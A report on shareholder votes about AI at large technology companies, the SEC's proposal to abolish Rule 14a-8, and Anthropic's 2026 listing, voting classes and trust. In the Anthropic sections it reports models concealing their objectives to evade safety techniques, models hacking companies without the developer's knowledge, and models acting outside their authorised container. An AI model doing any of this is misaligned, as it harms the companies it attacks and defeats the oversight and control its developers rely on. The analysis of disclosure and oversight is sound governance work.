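| AI for oil and gas producers | Report on climate and financial risks | Microsoft 8.8% (2025) |
| Board oversight | Add AI to the audit committee's duties | Alphabet 3.7% (2026) |
| Water | Report on water use in AI development | Alphabet 1.5% (2026) |
| Political and religious bias | Report on how the company oversees the risk | Microsoft 0.7% (2025) |

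None of these filers asked for the results of dangerous-capability tests, an assessment of whether the company could lose control of a model, or information about models it uses only internally. The other proposals on the ballots at Microsoft in 2025, which Microsoft (2025) lists in full, and at Alphabet in 2026 didn't ask for these either. Shareholders may have filed such a proposal elsewhere, and a company may have kept one off the ballot. Amazon, for example, sought to exclude seven proposals on various subjects in 2026, and none of them reached a vote. But most of the results so far concern other subjects, so they are poor evidence of how shareholders would vote on safety testing.

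The filers' interests probably explain much of the gap. The filers include unions, religious orders, church pension plans, climate investors and conservative campaigners, and most have applied an existing concern to AI. Few employ anyone who could judge the quality of a test for biological weapons knowledge.

Two of the proposals come fairly close to a safety question. In one, the pension plan of the United Church of Canada asked Alphabet to give its audit committee formal oversight of "the responsible development and deployment" of AI, as quoted in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. A committee with that duty might eventually see safety test results, but the filers did not ask Alphabet to publish any.

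The other proposal, on misuse at Microsoft, is a better template. PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation* shows that the filers asked how effective the company's checks were at "preventing, identifying, and addressing customer misuse" of its AI and cloud products. With few changes to the wording, a filer could ask the same question about people who use an AI model to break into computer networks.

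### Counting the votes without the founders

The low figures at Alphabet and Meta partly reflect their dual-class shares. The founders hold 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta, although they own less than 20% of either company's economic value. If insiders all oppose a proposal and everybody votes, a simple formula gives the support among the other shareholders:

independent support = total support ÷ share of votes that insiders do not hold

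Alphabet's data-use proposal won 12.3% of the vote in 2026. Shareholders other than the founders held 47.1% of the votes, so this support was equivalent to about 26% of the non-founder votes. The same calculation for Meta, 10.2% divided by 39.2%, also gives 26%.

The formula is useful for comparing companies. The proposal on data centres and emissions won 18.4% at Amazon, which has a single class of shares, but only 7.4% at Alphabet and 6.9% at Meta. Without the founders' votes, support was about 16% at Alphabet and 18% at Meta, so ordinary shareholders at the three companies evidently had similar views on the proposal.

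But the formula gives too low a figure because not everybody votes. Founders reliably vote and many small shareholders don't, so the founders' share of the votes cast is larger than their share of all votes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, allows a better estimate. Shareholders cast 12.37 billion of a possible 14.18 billion votes on the data-use proposal, including abstentions, and 1.51 billion were in favour. The founders' 52.9% comes to about 7.5 billion votes. If the founders cast all of these against the proposal, other shareholders cast about 4.87 billion votes, and 31% of those were in favour.

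The same analysis uses a different method to get 37.6%. It excludes all of Alphabet's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and are held by the founders and a few other people, and the calculation assumes that they all voted with the board. The analysis describes this method as conservative, but it gives the highest possible figure for support among the remaining shareholders. Their support was lower if any Class B holder backed the proposal or did not vote, and about a third is a reasonable estimate.

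Open MIC's 2024 figures also exclude the super-voting shares, so they may slightly overstate support. The majority it claims at Meta is narrow enough that a small overstatement could account for it.

Dual-class shares also make it harder to resubmit a proposal. The founders' votes count towards the SEC's resubmission thresholds, which are 15% after two votes and 25% after three. By the simple formula, a filer needs votes from about 32% of the other shareholders at Alphabet to reach 15%, and 38% at Meta. Reaching 25% would take 53% of the other shareholders at Alphabet and 64% at Meta.

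Shareholders at both companies have voted on the data-use proposal two years in a row, and it received less than 15% each time. If the current rule stays in force, either company could keep it off the 2027 ballot. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* concludes that the proposal has cleared the bar, but it applies the 15% test after three votes rather than two. Under the rule, the founders' opposition can keep a proposal off the ballot even when about a third of outside shareholders support it.

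### Why support fell

Dual-class shares cannot explain the fall in support, because Alphabet and Meta had them throughout. Microsoft is the clearest test because it has only one class of shares. When NLPC filed its training-data proposal there again in 2025, with the request worded identically, support dropped from 36.19% to 13.36%.

That comparison rules out several explanations. The filer was the same, and the request had not become more demanding. Better disclosure is not a convincing reason either, because Microsoft had already published its first annual report on responsible AI, in May 2024, when 36% of shareholders asked for more. The filer's case had arguably improved. According to National Legal and Policy Center's *The case to vote FOR Proposal 7 on the 2025 Proxy Ballot* (2025), Microsoft had answered the first proposal by saying that OpenAI, whose data practices NLPC criticised,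 was a separate organisation. A year later Microsoft was expanding its own model development and could hardly use that defence again.

A 23-point drop at Microsoft means about 1.2 billion votes switched, more than any single shareholder holds. Either several of the biggest fund managers changed their minds or many investors followed the same advice.

ISS sharply cut its support for environmental and social proposals in 2025. The figures for that cut exclude proposals from conservative groups, so they may not reflect how ISS treated this one. But the timing fits a change in ISS's advice, and it is hard to think of anything else that would move so many votes on an unchanged request in a single year.

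Two other AI-related proposals still drew substantial support at the same meeting. One on misuse by customers won 26.34%, and one on data centres in countries with poor human rights records won 27.48%. GeekWire notes that the votes followed a summer of protests over the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's technology. Their filers could point to something that had already happened, whereas NLPC wrote mostly about what might go wrong. A proposal on AI safety would probably do better if it were built around a documented incident, of which there are now plenty.

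The smaller fall in 2026 seems to have a duller cause. Support for the repeated proposals barely moved. The data-use proposal slipped by a tenth of a point at Alphabet and gained slightly at Meta, and Amazon's proposal on emissions lost less than two points. What dragged the average down was a handful of proposals that almost nobody liked. Glass Lewis and the Alphabet analysis between them give nine AI-related results for the three companies in 2026, which average 7.7%. Three of them are Alphabet's proposals on water and on its audit committee, and a proposal for a workers' AI advisory council at Amazon. Without those three, the average is 10.8%, higher than the figure for all AI proposals in 2025. (Glass Lewis gives support for the advisory council as 0.001%, which is so low that it may be a misprint, but a somewhat higher number would not change much.)

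*Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that average support for shareholder proposals of all kinds rose to 27.9% in the 2026 season, its highest level in recent years. A general decline therefore cannot explain any fall in support for AI proposals that year. Governance proposals, which investors support much more, make up a large part of the total, so AI filers cannot expect anything close to that average. But these figures show no sign that opposition to AI proposals is still hardening.

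### How boards, advisers and funds responded

Boards have nearly always replied that they already do what the filers want. In 2024 Meta's board pointed to its "five pillars of Responsible AI" and called the misinformation report "unnecessary". Alphabet cited its risk frameworks, product policies and testing. Later that year Microsoft's board opposed all six proposals on its ballot, saying it had programmes and safeguards in each area. In 2026 Shopify, the Canadian e-commerce company, dismissed a proposal on responsible AI as a "solution in search of a problem", and its shareholders voted the proposal down (McLauchlan, 2026, *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal*).

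These replies are partly fair, since the large companies publish a great deal about AI. But the filers of the misinformation and training-data proposals had asked how big the risks were, what the company was doing about them, and how it measured whether that worked. The boards mostly answered the second question by listing policies, which is easy to do and is little evidence of whether the policies have any effect.

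Glass Lewis reads the 2026 votes as a sign that investors will not override a board unless the filer has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution. It suggests that the audit committee proposal at Alphabet also lost support because such committees already have too much to do. This reading seems right for proposals that would reorganise a board, but it does less to explain the vote on training data at Microsoft, where the filer asked only for a report and left the directors free to run the company.

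Most of the investors who announced their support for these proposals in advance were European. Anima, an Italian fund manager, and Comgest, a French one, declared their support for the 2026 misinformation proposal at Alphabet, according to PRI's *Report on Generative Artificial Intelligence Misinformation and Disinformation*. Anima reasoned that an outside assessment could reveal gaps in the company's existing practices. Neither firm is large enough to affect the result much.

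Norway's $2 trillion wealth fund has more influence. It announced that it would support the 2025 proposal about Microsoft's operations in countries with serious human rights problems (Adomaitis, *Norway wealth fund to vote for human rights report at Microsoft AGM*). The fund also planned to vote against Satya Nadella's pay and his reappointment as chair of the board. Nadella still won 93.46% of the vote.

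BlackRock, the largest outside investor on record at Alphabet, holds 2.5% of the votes. Its support would have added about two and a half points to a proposal's total, or five to eight points to independent support, depending on how that is calculated. That might persuade the board to take the subject more seriously, but it would not come close to changing the outcome.

### What the companies published

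It is hard to find a disclosure that clearly resulted from one of these votes. Microsoft published its first report on responsible AI five months after Arjuna's proposal won 21%, but the company had promised the White House such a report in July 2023, before the vote.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* is wrong, for a similar reason, to credit the audit committee proposal with moving the company before the vote. Its evidence is that Alphabet set up a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 and cited it when opposing the proposal. But the filers must have written the proposal after the committee existed, because in it they complained that Alphabet had removed oversight of civil and human rights from the charters of both that committee and the audit committee that same month. Alphabet had therefore reduced the oversight they cared about, and the new committee met only once in 2025.

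Filers have had more success on the misuse of Microsoft's products. On 5 November 2025, a month before the vote, Microsoft told shareholders in its *Additional Information Regarding 2025 Annual Shareholders Meeting* (2025) that it was creating a way to raise concerns about how its technology was used and strengthening its human rights checks. In June 2026 it published a five-page summary of its investigation into the Israeli military's use of its cloud. Journalists and its employees had also been pressing the company, so the shareholders can claim only part of the credit.

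The filers set out their objections in Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). An early review by Microsoft had missed the misuse, and a second one, begun after press reports, found that the military had stored mass surveillance data on Palestinians. The summary did not explain how the investigators had worked or whether anyone had used the data to choose targets in Gaza, and it set no deadlines for the promised improvements. Meta's summary of its India assessment had left similar gaps four years earlier. Companies seem to answer investors' questions about seriously embarrassing matters with short summaries they write themselves.

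The investors therefore filed the proposal again, and Microsoft's shareholders will vote on it on 8 December 2026. The lead filer, a Catholic religious order, and its 55 co-filers hold more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, compared with $80 million held by the filers of the 2025 version. These holdings are still a tiny part of the company and are little guide to how the large fund managers will vote. In June, Trillium Asset Management also filed a proposal for a climate plan covering Microsoft's AI data centres, according to As You Sow's *Microsoft Corp* (2026).

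In 2026, Microsoft agreed with NLPC to keep accepting shareholder proposals through 2027 even if the SEC abolishes the federal rule on them, according to Holloway (2026), in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*. The agreement was not about AI. Mr. CorpGov (2026), in *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*, describes it as a settlement and notes that NLPC has filed the same request at Oracle and Procter & Gamble.

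## The US proposal to abolish the federal shareholder proposal rule

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, the federal shareholder proposal rule. Every shareholder vote on AI at the big technology companies took place under this rule. Without it, state law and each company's bylaws (its internal rules) would determine whether shareholders get such votes.

### How the SEC withdrew

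In October 2025 Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, called for a "fundamental reassessment" of the rule. The next month the agency's staff stopped ruling on most requests to exclude proposals, saying that a long government shutdown had left them with too much other work. They made an exception for companies arguing that state law did not allow shareholders to vote on the subject, an argument Atkins had invited companies to use against advisory proposals in general. In a July 2026 speech, *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*, he said he was surprised that no company had tried it.

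On 14 August 2026 the SEC staff ended the exception and stopped issuing letters of no objection. A company that wants to leave out a proposal must still send its reasons to the SEC and the filer, but the agency will not reply. Keel, May and colleagues, lawyers at Jones Day who advise companies, consider this a small change because the staff had issued the letters without assessing the company's argument (*SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*, 2026).

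The Commission published its proposal to rescind the rule a month later. Comments closed on 20 November, and a final vote could come before the 2027 meetings, according to *Lobby Day* (McRitchie 2026), a set of talking points for investors visiting Congress. Filers usually submit proposals between October and January for meetings in the spring, so many must file this year without knowing whether the rule will still exist when shareholders vote. McRitchie, a long-time filer, wants the current rule to cover proposals that companies have already received.

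### The Commission's case

The SEC's main argument is that it never had the power to adopt the rule. Section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets it regulate how companies solicit shareholders' votes. The Commission now argues that this power does not extend to deciding which proposals a company must print, because state law governs the relationship between a company and its shareholders. Atkins replies that "longevity is not a substitute for legal authority" when critics object that the rule has existed since 1942.

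The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) also summarises the agency's policy reasons. The agency believes that the original justifications for the rule have weakened or never proved true, that the rule forces federal officials to judge questions of state law, and that it has discouraged states and companies from writing their own rules. It estimates that rescission would save about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal.

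Atkins also complains about who uses the rule. One person was the sole or lead filer of about 41% of the proposals that reached a vote in the year to June 2026, and only 8% of that person's proposals won a majority. Atkins didn't name the filer, but it is evidently John Chevedden, an individual investor who mostly files proposals on corporate governance.

The 41% figure is striking, but the 8% figure is weak evidence against Chevedden. In *The 2026 Shareholder Proposal Exclusion Experience and Takeaways for the 2027 Season*, Gerber and Gim (2026) counted 29 majority votes across all filers by early July. Figures from the proxy adviser Glass Lewis imply that about 385 proposals reached a vote, so the success rate for all filers was also about 8%. Proposals have also often led companies to change without winning a majority.

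### The opponents' case

As You Sow (2026) condemned the plan two weeks before the SEC published it. The investor network Ceres later urged the agency to withdraw it, and the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, submitted evidence to defend the existing rule.

Lewis and colleagues point out that the Commission has repeatedly affirmed its authority over shareholder proposals, most recently in 2022. The outcome of this legal dispute matters more than the policy reasons for abolishing the rule. A later Commission could bring the rule back if the SEC abolished it only because it cost too much, but only Congress could restore it if the courts agree that the SEC never had the power. McRitchie wants Congress to be ready to do so, and notes that even some supporters of rescission have called for a federal statute.

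Opponents also object that the SEC counted the costs of proposals but put no dollar value on any benefit. McRitchie cites research by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe, who found that a company's shares rose about 1.3% more than expected when a governance proposal passed. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $130 million, more than three times what the SEC expects the whole market to save in a year. Proposals also helped spread proxy access, the right of shareholders to put their own director candidates on the company's ballot, from six companies to about 800.

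This is good evidence that the SEC's calculation is incomplete. It is much weaker evidence about AI proposals, because the research covers governance reforms that won their votes, and no AI proposal at the big technology companies has won.

Conservative filers would lose the rule too. The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC) submitted 28 of the governance proposals on ballots in the 2026 season, up from six a year earlier. Most of the 28 were proposals to separate the roles of chair and chief executive. NLPC's agreement with Microsoft shows that it wants to keep the ability to file proposals even if the federal rule is abolished.

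### What happened in 2026 without staff review

Atkins calls the 2026 season a "proof of concept". Companies did not exclude most proposals once staff stopped reviewing exclusions, although some people had predicted they would. Gerber and Gim count about 165 proposals excluded by about 135 companies. Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Post Season Report* (2026) puts the share of proposals excluded at 22%, close to the year before. Estimates of how far filings fell range from about 20% to 47%, but the same sources report that exclusions fell by about as much.

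Although the average held steady, companies excluded proposals from a different mix of investors. Holt, Purcell and Zagoroff (2026), in *Tracking Shareholder Proposals and Company Exclusions*, an analysis for Glass Lewis, found that the share of exclusion notices aimed at fund managers, pension funds and similar investors fell by more than half, while Chevedden's share nearly doubled. Chevedden filed about 45% of the excluded proposals and 41% of those that reached a vote. So companies seem to have excluded Chevedden's proposals at close to the average rate and institutions' proposals less often.

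The likely reason is that institutions can afford to sue. Lewis and colleagues, who want staff review back, accuse companies of working out which filers would go to court. Gerber and Gim, who advise companies, agree that the risk of a lawsuit may come only from institutions. Since both sides describe the same calculation, companies probably do make it, which would put a small foundation with a proposal on AI safety at a disadvantage.

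Six filers sued. Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026) counts fewer than 30 such lawsuits in the previous 50 years.

| Company | Filer | Subject of the proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | New York City pension funds | Workforce diversity data | Settled; proposal won 28.7% |
| PepsiCo | Shareholder linked to PETA | Animals in the supply chain | Settled; proposal won 9% |
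| Axon | Nathan Cummings Foundation | Political spending | Settled; company agreed to publish it for five years |
| BJ's Wholesale Club | New York State Common Retirement Fund | Deforestation | Court ordered the company to include it; filer later withdrew it |
| UnitedHealth | Fonds des Missions | Health effects of acquisitions | Judge refused an order; proposal excluded |
| Chubb | As You Sow | Recovering climate losses from those responsible | Judge refused an emergency order; proposal apparently excluded |

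Atkins treats the small number of suits as a sign that the system worked, and mentions that one ended in the company's favour and three in settlements. He doesn't mention the order against BJ's, or that the filers got something in every settlement. In four of the six suits, the filers got a place on the ballot or the disclosure they had asked for, which suggests that at least some of the other 159 or so exclusions would not have survived a challenge.

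Amazon was much more aggressive than the average company in keeping shareholder proposals from a vote. *Amazon Shareholder Proposals* (Grogan-Fenn, 2026) reports that the company blocked seven, on subjects including AI, lobbying and plastics. Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) Proxy filing summary* puts the final number blocked at nine out of thirteen.

One of the seven came from the American Baptist Home Mission Societies and concerned Amazon's AI services to governments. Amazon's lawyer argued that it covered substantially the same subject as earlier proposals that had won too little support. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Block Investor Vote on AI Services for Israel, DHS* reports that one of those won 16.8% in 2024. That is enough to resubmit a subject after two votes but not after three, so an exclusion can depend on which earlier proposals count as the same subject. SEC staff used to decide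 that. Grogan-Fenn thinks they might well have sided with Amazon, so their absence can't be entirely blamed for the vote not being held.

A single season is also a poor guide to what companies would do under permanent rules. Lewis and colleagues argue that companies were cautious in 2026 because they expected the suspension to be temporary, and would become bolder if it lasted. Several investor groups reported more private agreements with companies than usual, which Atkins cites as a success, but those companies were negotiating with filers who still had a federal right to a place on the ballot and could sue to enforce it.

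### State law, bylaws and promises

Ballotpedia notes that if the rule is abolished, a shareholder's rights will depend on where the company is incorporated. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the law neither guarantees advisory proposals a place on the company's ballot nor clearly forbids them. Delaware's legislature could create a right to include them, and the SEC hopes that states will start writing their own rules.

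Since September 2025, Texas has let listed companies set much stricter conditions for shareholder proposals if they are incorporated in the state and have their headquarters or a stock exchange listing there. A filer must hold at least $1 million of shares or 3% of the votes for six months, compared with a federal minimum of $2,000, and must solicit the holders of two thirds of the voting power. Large pension funds can easily meet the $1 million threshold. The solicitation requirement is harder, because it means paying for something close to a full proxy campaign to get an advisory vote.

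States also have little reason to give filers generous rights, because managers and directors largely decide where a company incorporates, and Delaware and Texas compete for those incorporations. Atkins has asked the competing states to make sure their laws do not allow the "politicization of shareholder meetings".

Where state law does not cover shareholder proposals, companies could set their own terms in their bylaws. A company might keep the federal conditions, raise the ownership threshold, or accept only proposals on governance. Boards can often change bylaws without shareholder approval, so they may be able to remove a right that exists only in the bylaws. Shareholders can usually amend bylaws too, and while Rule 14a-8 remains in force, they could use it to propose a bylaw that preserves their access to the ballot.

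Some companies may promise to keep accepting shareholder proposals if the rule is abolished. Microsoft's agreement with NLPC runs through 2027, so it probably covers that December's annual meeting but no later ones. Shareholders who didn't sign the agreement may also have no way to enforce it. Microsoft gave up little by agreeing, since it has won every AI vote so far, and companies in the same position could make similar agreements without giving up much either.

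### The tools that would remain

Shareholders could still raise a proposal at the meeting if state law and the company's bylaws allow it. But the SEC has also proposed changing Rule 14a-4(c), which limits when management can use the proxies it has collected to vote on proposals that are not on its proxy card. Under the amendment, management could vote those shares as it liked unless the shareholder who gave the proxy had ticked a box to prevent it.

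Suppose shareholders return 100 votes on the company's card, 30 of them from investors who want a report on AI safety. If the holders of only ten votes tick the box, management can cast the other 90 against the proposal. The recorded result would then show almost no support, even though investors with 30 of the 100 votes wanted the report. The SEC lists reversing the default among the alternatives it considered.

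A filer with money can avoid this problem by sending out its own proxy card. In 2026, after BJ's planned to exclude Trillium Asset Management's proposal on greenhouse gas emissions, Trillium threatened to submit it under the bylaws, together with several proposals on governance, and ask other shareholders for their votes. BJ's put the original proposal back on its ballot, and Trillium later withdrew it. The limit of one proposal per filer does not apply to this route. Since 2021, SEC rules have also let such a filer list the company's director candidates on its card, so shareholders can cast all their votes on that card. Companies can make this route harder by tightening their bylaws.

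Investors can vote against directors without a shareholder proposal. In January 2026, *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) warned that some institutions might hold boards accountable for excluding proposals. Few seem to have done so. Gerber and Gim looked at about 100 directors who chaired the governance committees of companies that had excluded proposals. Only a dozen won less than 85% of the vote, mostly for other apparent reasons, such as dual-class shares. Investors also campaigned against directors at Amazon (PRI, *Amazon Vote No on Directors (Jonathan Rubinstein)*, 2026), but shareholders approved everything the company put to them.

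These campaigns may soon become harder to run. The same day, the SEC (2026) separately proposed to stop accepting notices of exempt solicitation, which investors file in the agency's database to share their arguments with other shareholders. Investors could still publish their arguments on their own websites, but other shareholders would have to know where to look.

By inspecting company records, shareholders can obtain documents that no vote would produce. Delaware lets a shareholder see certain records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Since a change in 2025, these have mostly been formal records, including board minutes and materials given to directors. A board briefing on dangerous-capability tests could qualify, but the company can insist on confidentiality, which might prevent the shareholder from telling anyone else what the briefing contained.

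Abolishing Rule 14a-8 would mostly end lawsuits like those of 2026, because the filers were enforcing that rule. Shareholders could still sue directors for ignoring a serious danger in bad faith, though that is very hard to prove. They could also sue the company for misleading investors. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the anti-fraud rule investors most often rely on covers half-truths but not pure silence. An AI developer therefore risks a lawsuit under that rule if it publishes a misleading account of its safety tests, but not if it publishes nothing about them.

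## Anthropic's stock market listing and what shareholders can ask of it

Until November 2026, public shareholders who wanted to question Anthropic about safety had to go through the listed companies that had invested in it. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The public offering and a private sale to seven technology companies raised about $119.5 billion before fees, according to Anthropic (2026). To list, the company had to publish a prospectus under strict legal liability. Ordinary investors also got votes, though too few to outvote the founders.

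### What the law made Anthropic publish

A prospectus must describe the main risks of buying the shares. If it contains a material falsehood or omits something the law requires, buyers can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Leaving out information is therefore legally riskier in a prospectus than in a system card, because the anti-fraud rule that covers a company's other statements does not apply to pure silence. But the law covers risks to the investment, which a company can usually describe without publishing any test results.

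Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October, and about 94 of the roughly 300 pages cover risks (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The length is weak evidence of openness, since broad warnings help a company defend itself if its shares later collapse. But some of the content was unusual. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe.

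Anthropic was more specific about its own use of its models, writing that they produce a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, could spoil that work or plant weaknesses in later models. Anthropic also wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". A shareholder could quote that admission in a proposal and ask for the results of those measurements.

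Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who read the prospectus closely for *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company had played down the danger. He found that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most alignment problems as ordinary technical ones. Nolan and Mowshowitz were probably judging the warnings by different standards. The warnings are extraordinary for a prospectus, but mild compared with what Anthropic's staff say in public. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

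So investors already knew the general warning. According to Direct Message News (2026), the shares closed their first day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. That rise does not show how investors would react to a bad safety result that nobody had heard about.

### Incidents and the power to stop a release

Members of Congress had asked Anthropic for more specific information before it listed. In July 2026 the company disclosed several cybersecurity incidents involving its models. In August the Texas congressman Greg Casar and colleagues asked for the logs of three incidents in which, according to his office, the models had hacked companies without Anthropic's knowledge. They also asked how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in. On 2 September Casar complained that Anthropic had not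 released the logs or answered that question, and had not fully answered most of the others (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). The request was made by letter rather than subpoena, so Anthropic could decide how much to answer.

In the passages about internal use that Nolan quotes, Anthropic described what a misaligned model could do but gave no such count. Securities law offers investors some protection against warnings that are too hypothetical. In 2023 a federal appeals court let Facebook's shareholders sue because the company had described misuse of its users' data as only a possibility when it had already happened. That ruling gives companies a reason to admit that incidents have occurred, but it does not require them to publish a count or the logs.

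Anthropic gave a fuller account of who decides on releases, described in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). Before each release, an internal team studies whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks. The company then decides case by case and may delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. A board committee on safety and risk helps with oversight.

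The names of the decision-makers come from the company's separate safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which was already public. Under its procedure for risk reports, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' systems would pose the risk anyway.

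Sharma asks what happens when these people disagree, and whether a company would keep to a decision to delay a launch if it missed a revenue target. He suggests that companies model the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. Shareholders could ask for the result, which would reveal nothing useful to an attacker. The question matters at Anthropic, which had about $70.7 billion in contractual commitments due in the twelve months after September 2026 (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026).

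### Risks to investors and risks to everyone else

*Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) criticises the company for describing each harm as a possible risk to itself. Anthropic even listed its public statements about AI risk as a risk, because they could be used against it in court. It also warned that its position on safety could bring "political backlash", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

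Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, keeps a register of harms from AI and proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about harm to other people. Some of his examples are unfair to Anthropic, such as a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm that wrongly flagged people and had nothing to do with the company.

Chakravorti's argument about Anthropic's legal form is stronger. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits with the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware requires such companies to report periodically on how they have served these interests, and Chakravorti complains that Anthropic has so far described its efforts more than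 their results. A shareholder could therefore ask Anthropic to include specific safety figures in a report it already has to write, which would be harder to dismiss as a burden than a request for a new report.

### Who holds the votes

Anthropic has five classes of common stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
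| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Suppose a shareholder proposes an annual count of safety incidents. If the proposal gets every Class A vote but the founders vote their Class F share against it, it receives 49.9% of the vote and fails. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement to investors that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

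The practical ceiling is lower still, because the founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. The company put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of its stock, into a charitable fund, so it must have around 17 billion shares. The fund, Amazon and Google together hold about a third of those as non-voting shares. This leaves at most about 11 billion Class A shares, of which the founders' 1.7 billion are roughly 15%. If the founders vote these shares against a proposal too, the proposal can get no more than about 42% of the vote.

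About a third of Alphabet's outside shareholders supported the data-use proposal in 2026. The same level of support among Anthropic's outside shareholders would give a recorded vote of about 14%, just below what the current rule requires to bring a subject back after two votes.

A proposal can still pass if enough founders support it. If a majority of them cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. When all seven founders take a side, one side has a majority, so a deadlock would require a founder to abstain or leave. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, filers mainly need to persuade four founders of a company that presents safety as its purpose.

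Public shareholders have no say over the four directors whom the trust elects, and the founders' share alone decides the election of the other three. An investor can vote against those three but cannot threaten their seats as Engine No. 1 threatened those of Exxon directors. The trust has five positions, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The trustees appoint their own successors. The four current trustees come from global health, national security policy, central banking and physics. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

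Listing did make the trust's rules public. On 7 October the agreement that governs it was still secret, as loops (2026), a pseudonymous author on the forum LessWrong, noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Anthropic then filed it with the prospectus. Outside shareholders can enforce the agreement in court only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. By the rough count above, that is about a billion shares, nearly as many as Anthropic sold in the offering, and they would have cost around $90 billion at the offer price. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed company need only $2 million of shares between them to sue over the company's duty to balance profit and public benefit, though the law gives directors considerable protection in such cases.

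### Why Anthropic chose this structure

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust as a way to ensure that managers responsibly balance the company's goals as a public benefit corporation. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, two people familiar with the plans for the founders' votes said the votes would help insulate the company's leaders from outside shareholder pressure.

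There is a reasonable safety argument for letting founders control the vote, because they can refuse investors who paid for fast growth and could press Anthropic to release a model early. But the same voting power also lets them refuse a pension fund that wants to know how many times a model escaped its controls.

Legal power can also fail in practice. OpenAI's non-profit board used its authority to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, then reversed the decision when nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to leave. Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune (2026) that the directors had achieved the exact opposite of what they wanted. Anthropic's trust could face the same threat from staff if it tried to stop a release they supported, although employees worried about safety might also pressure the founders.

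### Requests to delay the listing

SOC Investment Group, which works with pension funds sponsored by American unions, tried to put pressure on Anthropic in the weeks before the listing, when the company still needed investors' money. In September it asked Anthropic to delay the listing over safety concerns, according to Investing.com's *SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO*. On 21 October it asked three of the banks handling the sale, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan, to postpone the sale, and on 10 November it wrote to prospective investors urging caution. The group's *Artificial Intelligence* page collects the letters to the banks and investors and lists no replies.

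New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, made a similar request. AFP's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026) reports that Levine wrote to Amodei in mid-October, citing growing concerns about safety and security. Amodei had himself called for the whole industry to slow down its most advanced work.

The sale went ahead, and all three banks took part. They and the other underwriters also bought all 147 million extra shares that Anthropic had offered them. This suggests that demand was strong, and a threat not to buy has little force when many others want the shares.

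A delay was also an awkward request because Anthropic could not easily grant part of it, and outsiders would learn nothing new about its safety work from a refusal. If investors had jointly asked for the figure on models leaving their containers, Anthropic could have answered without moving the date of the sale, and a refusal would at least have left a precise question on the record.

### When shareholders could first file a proposal

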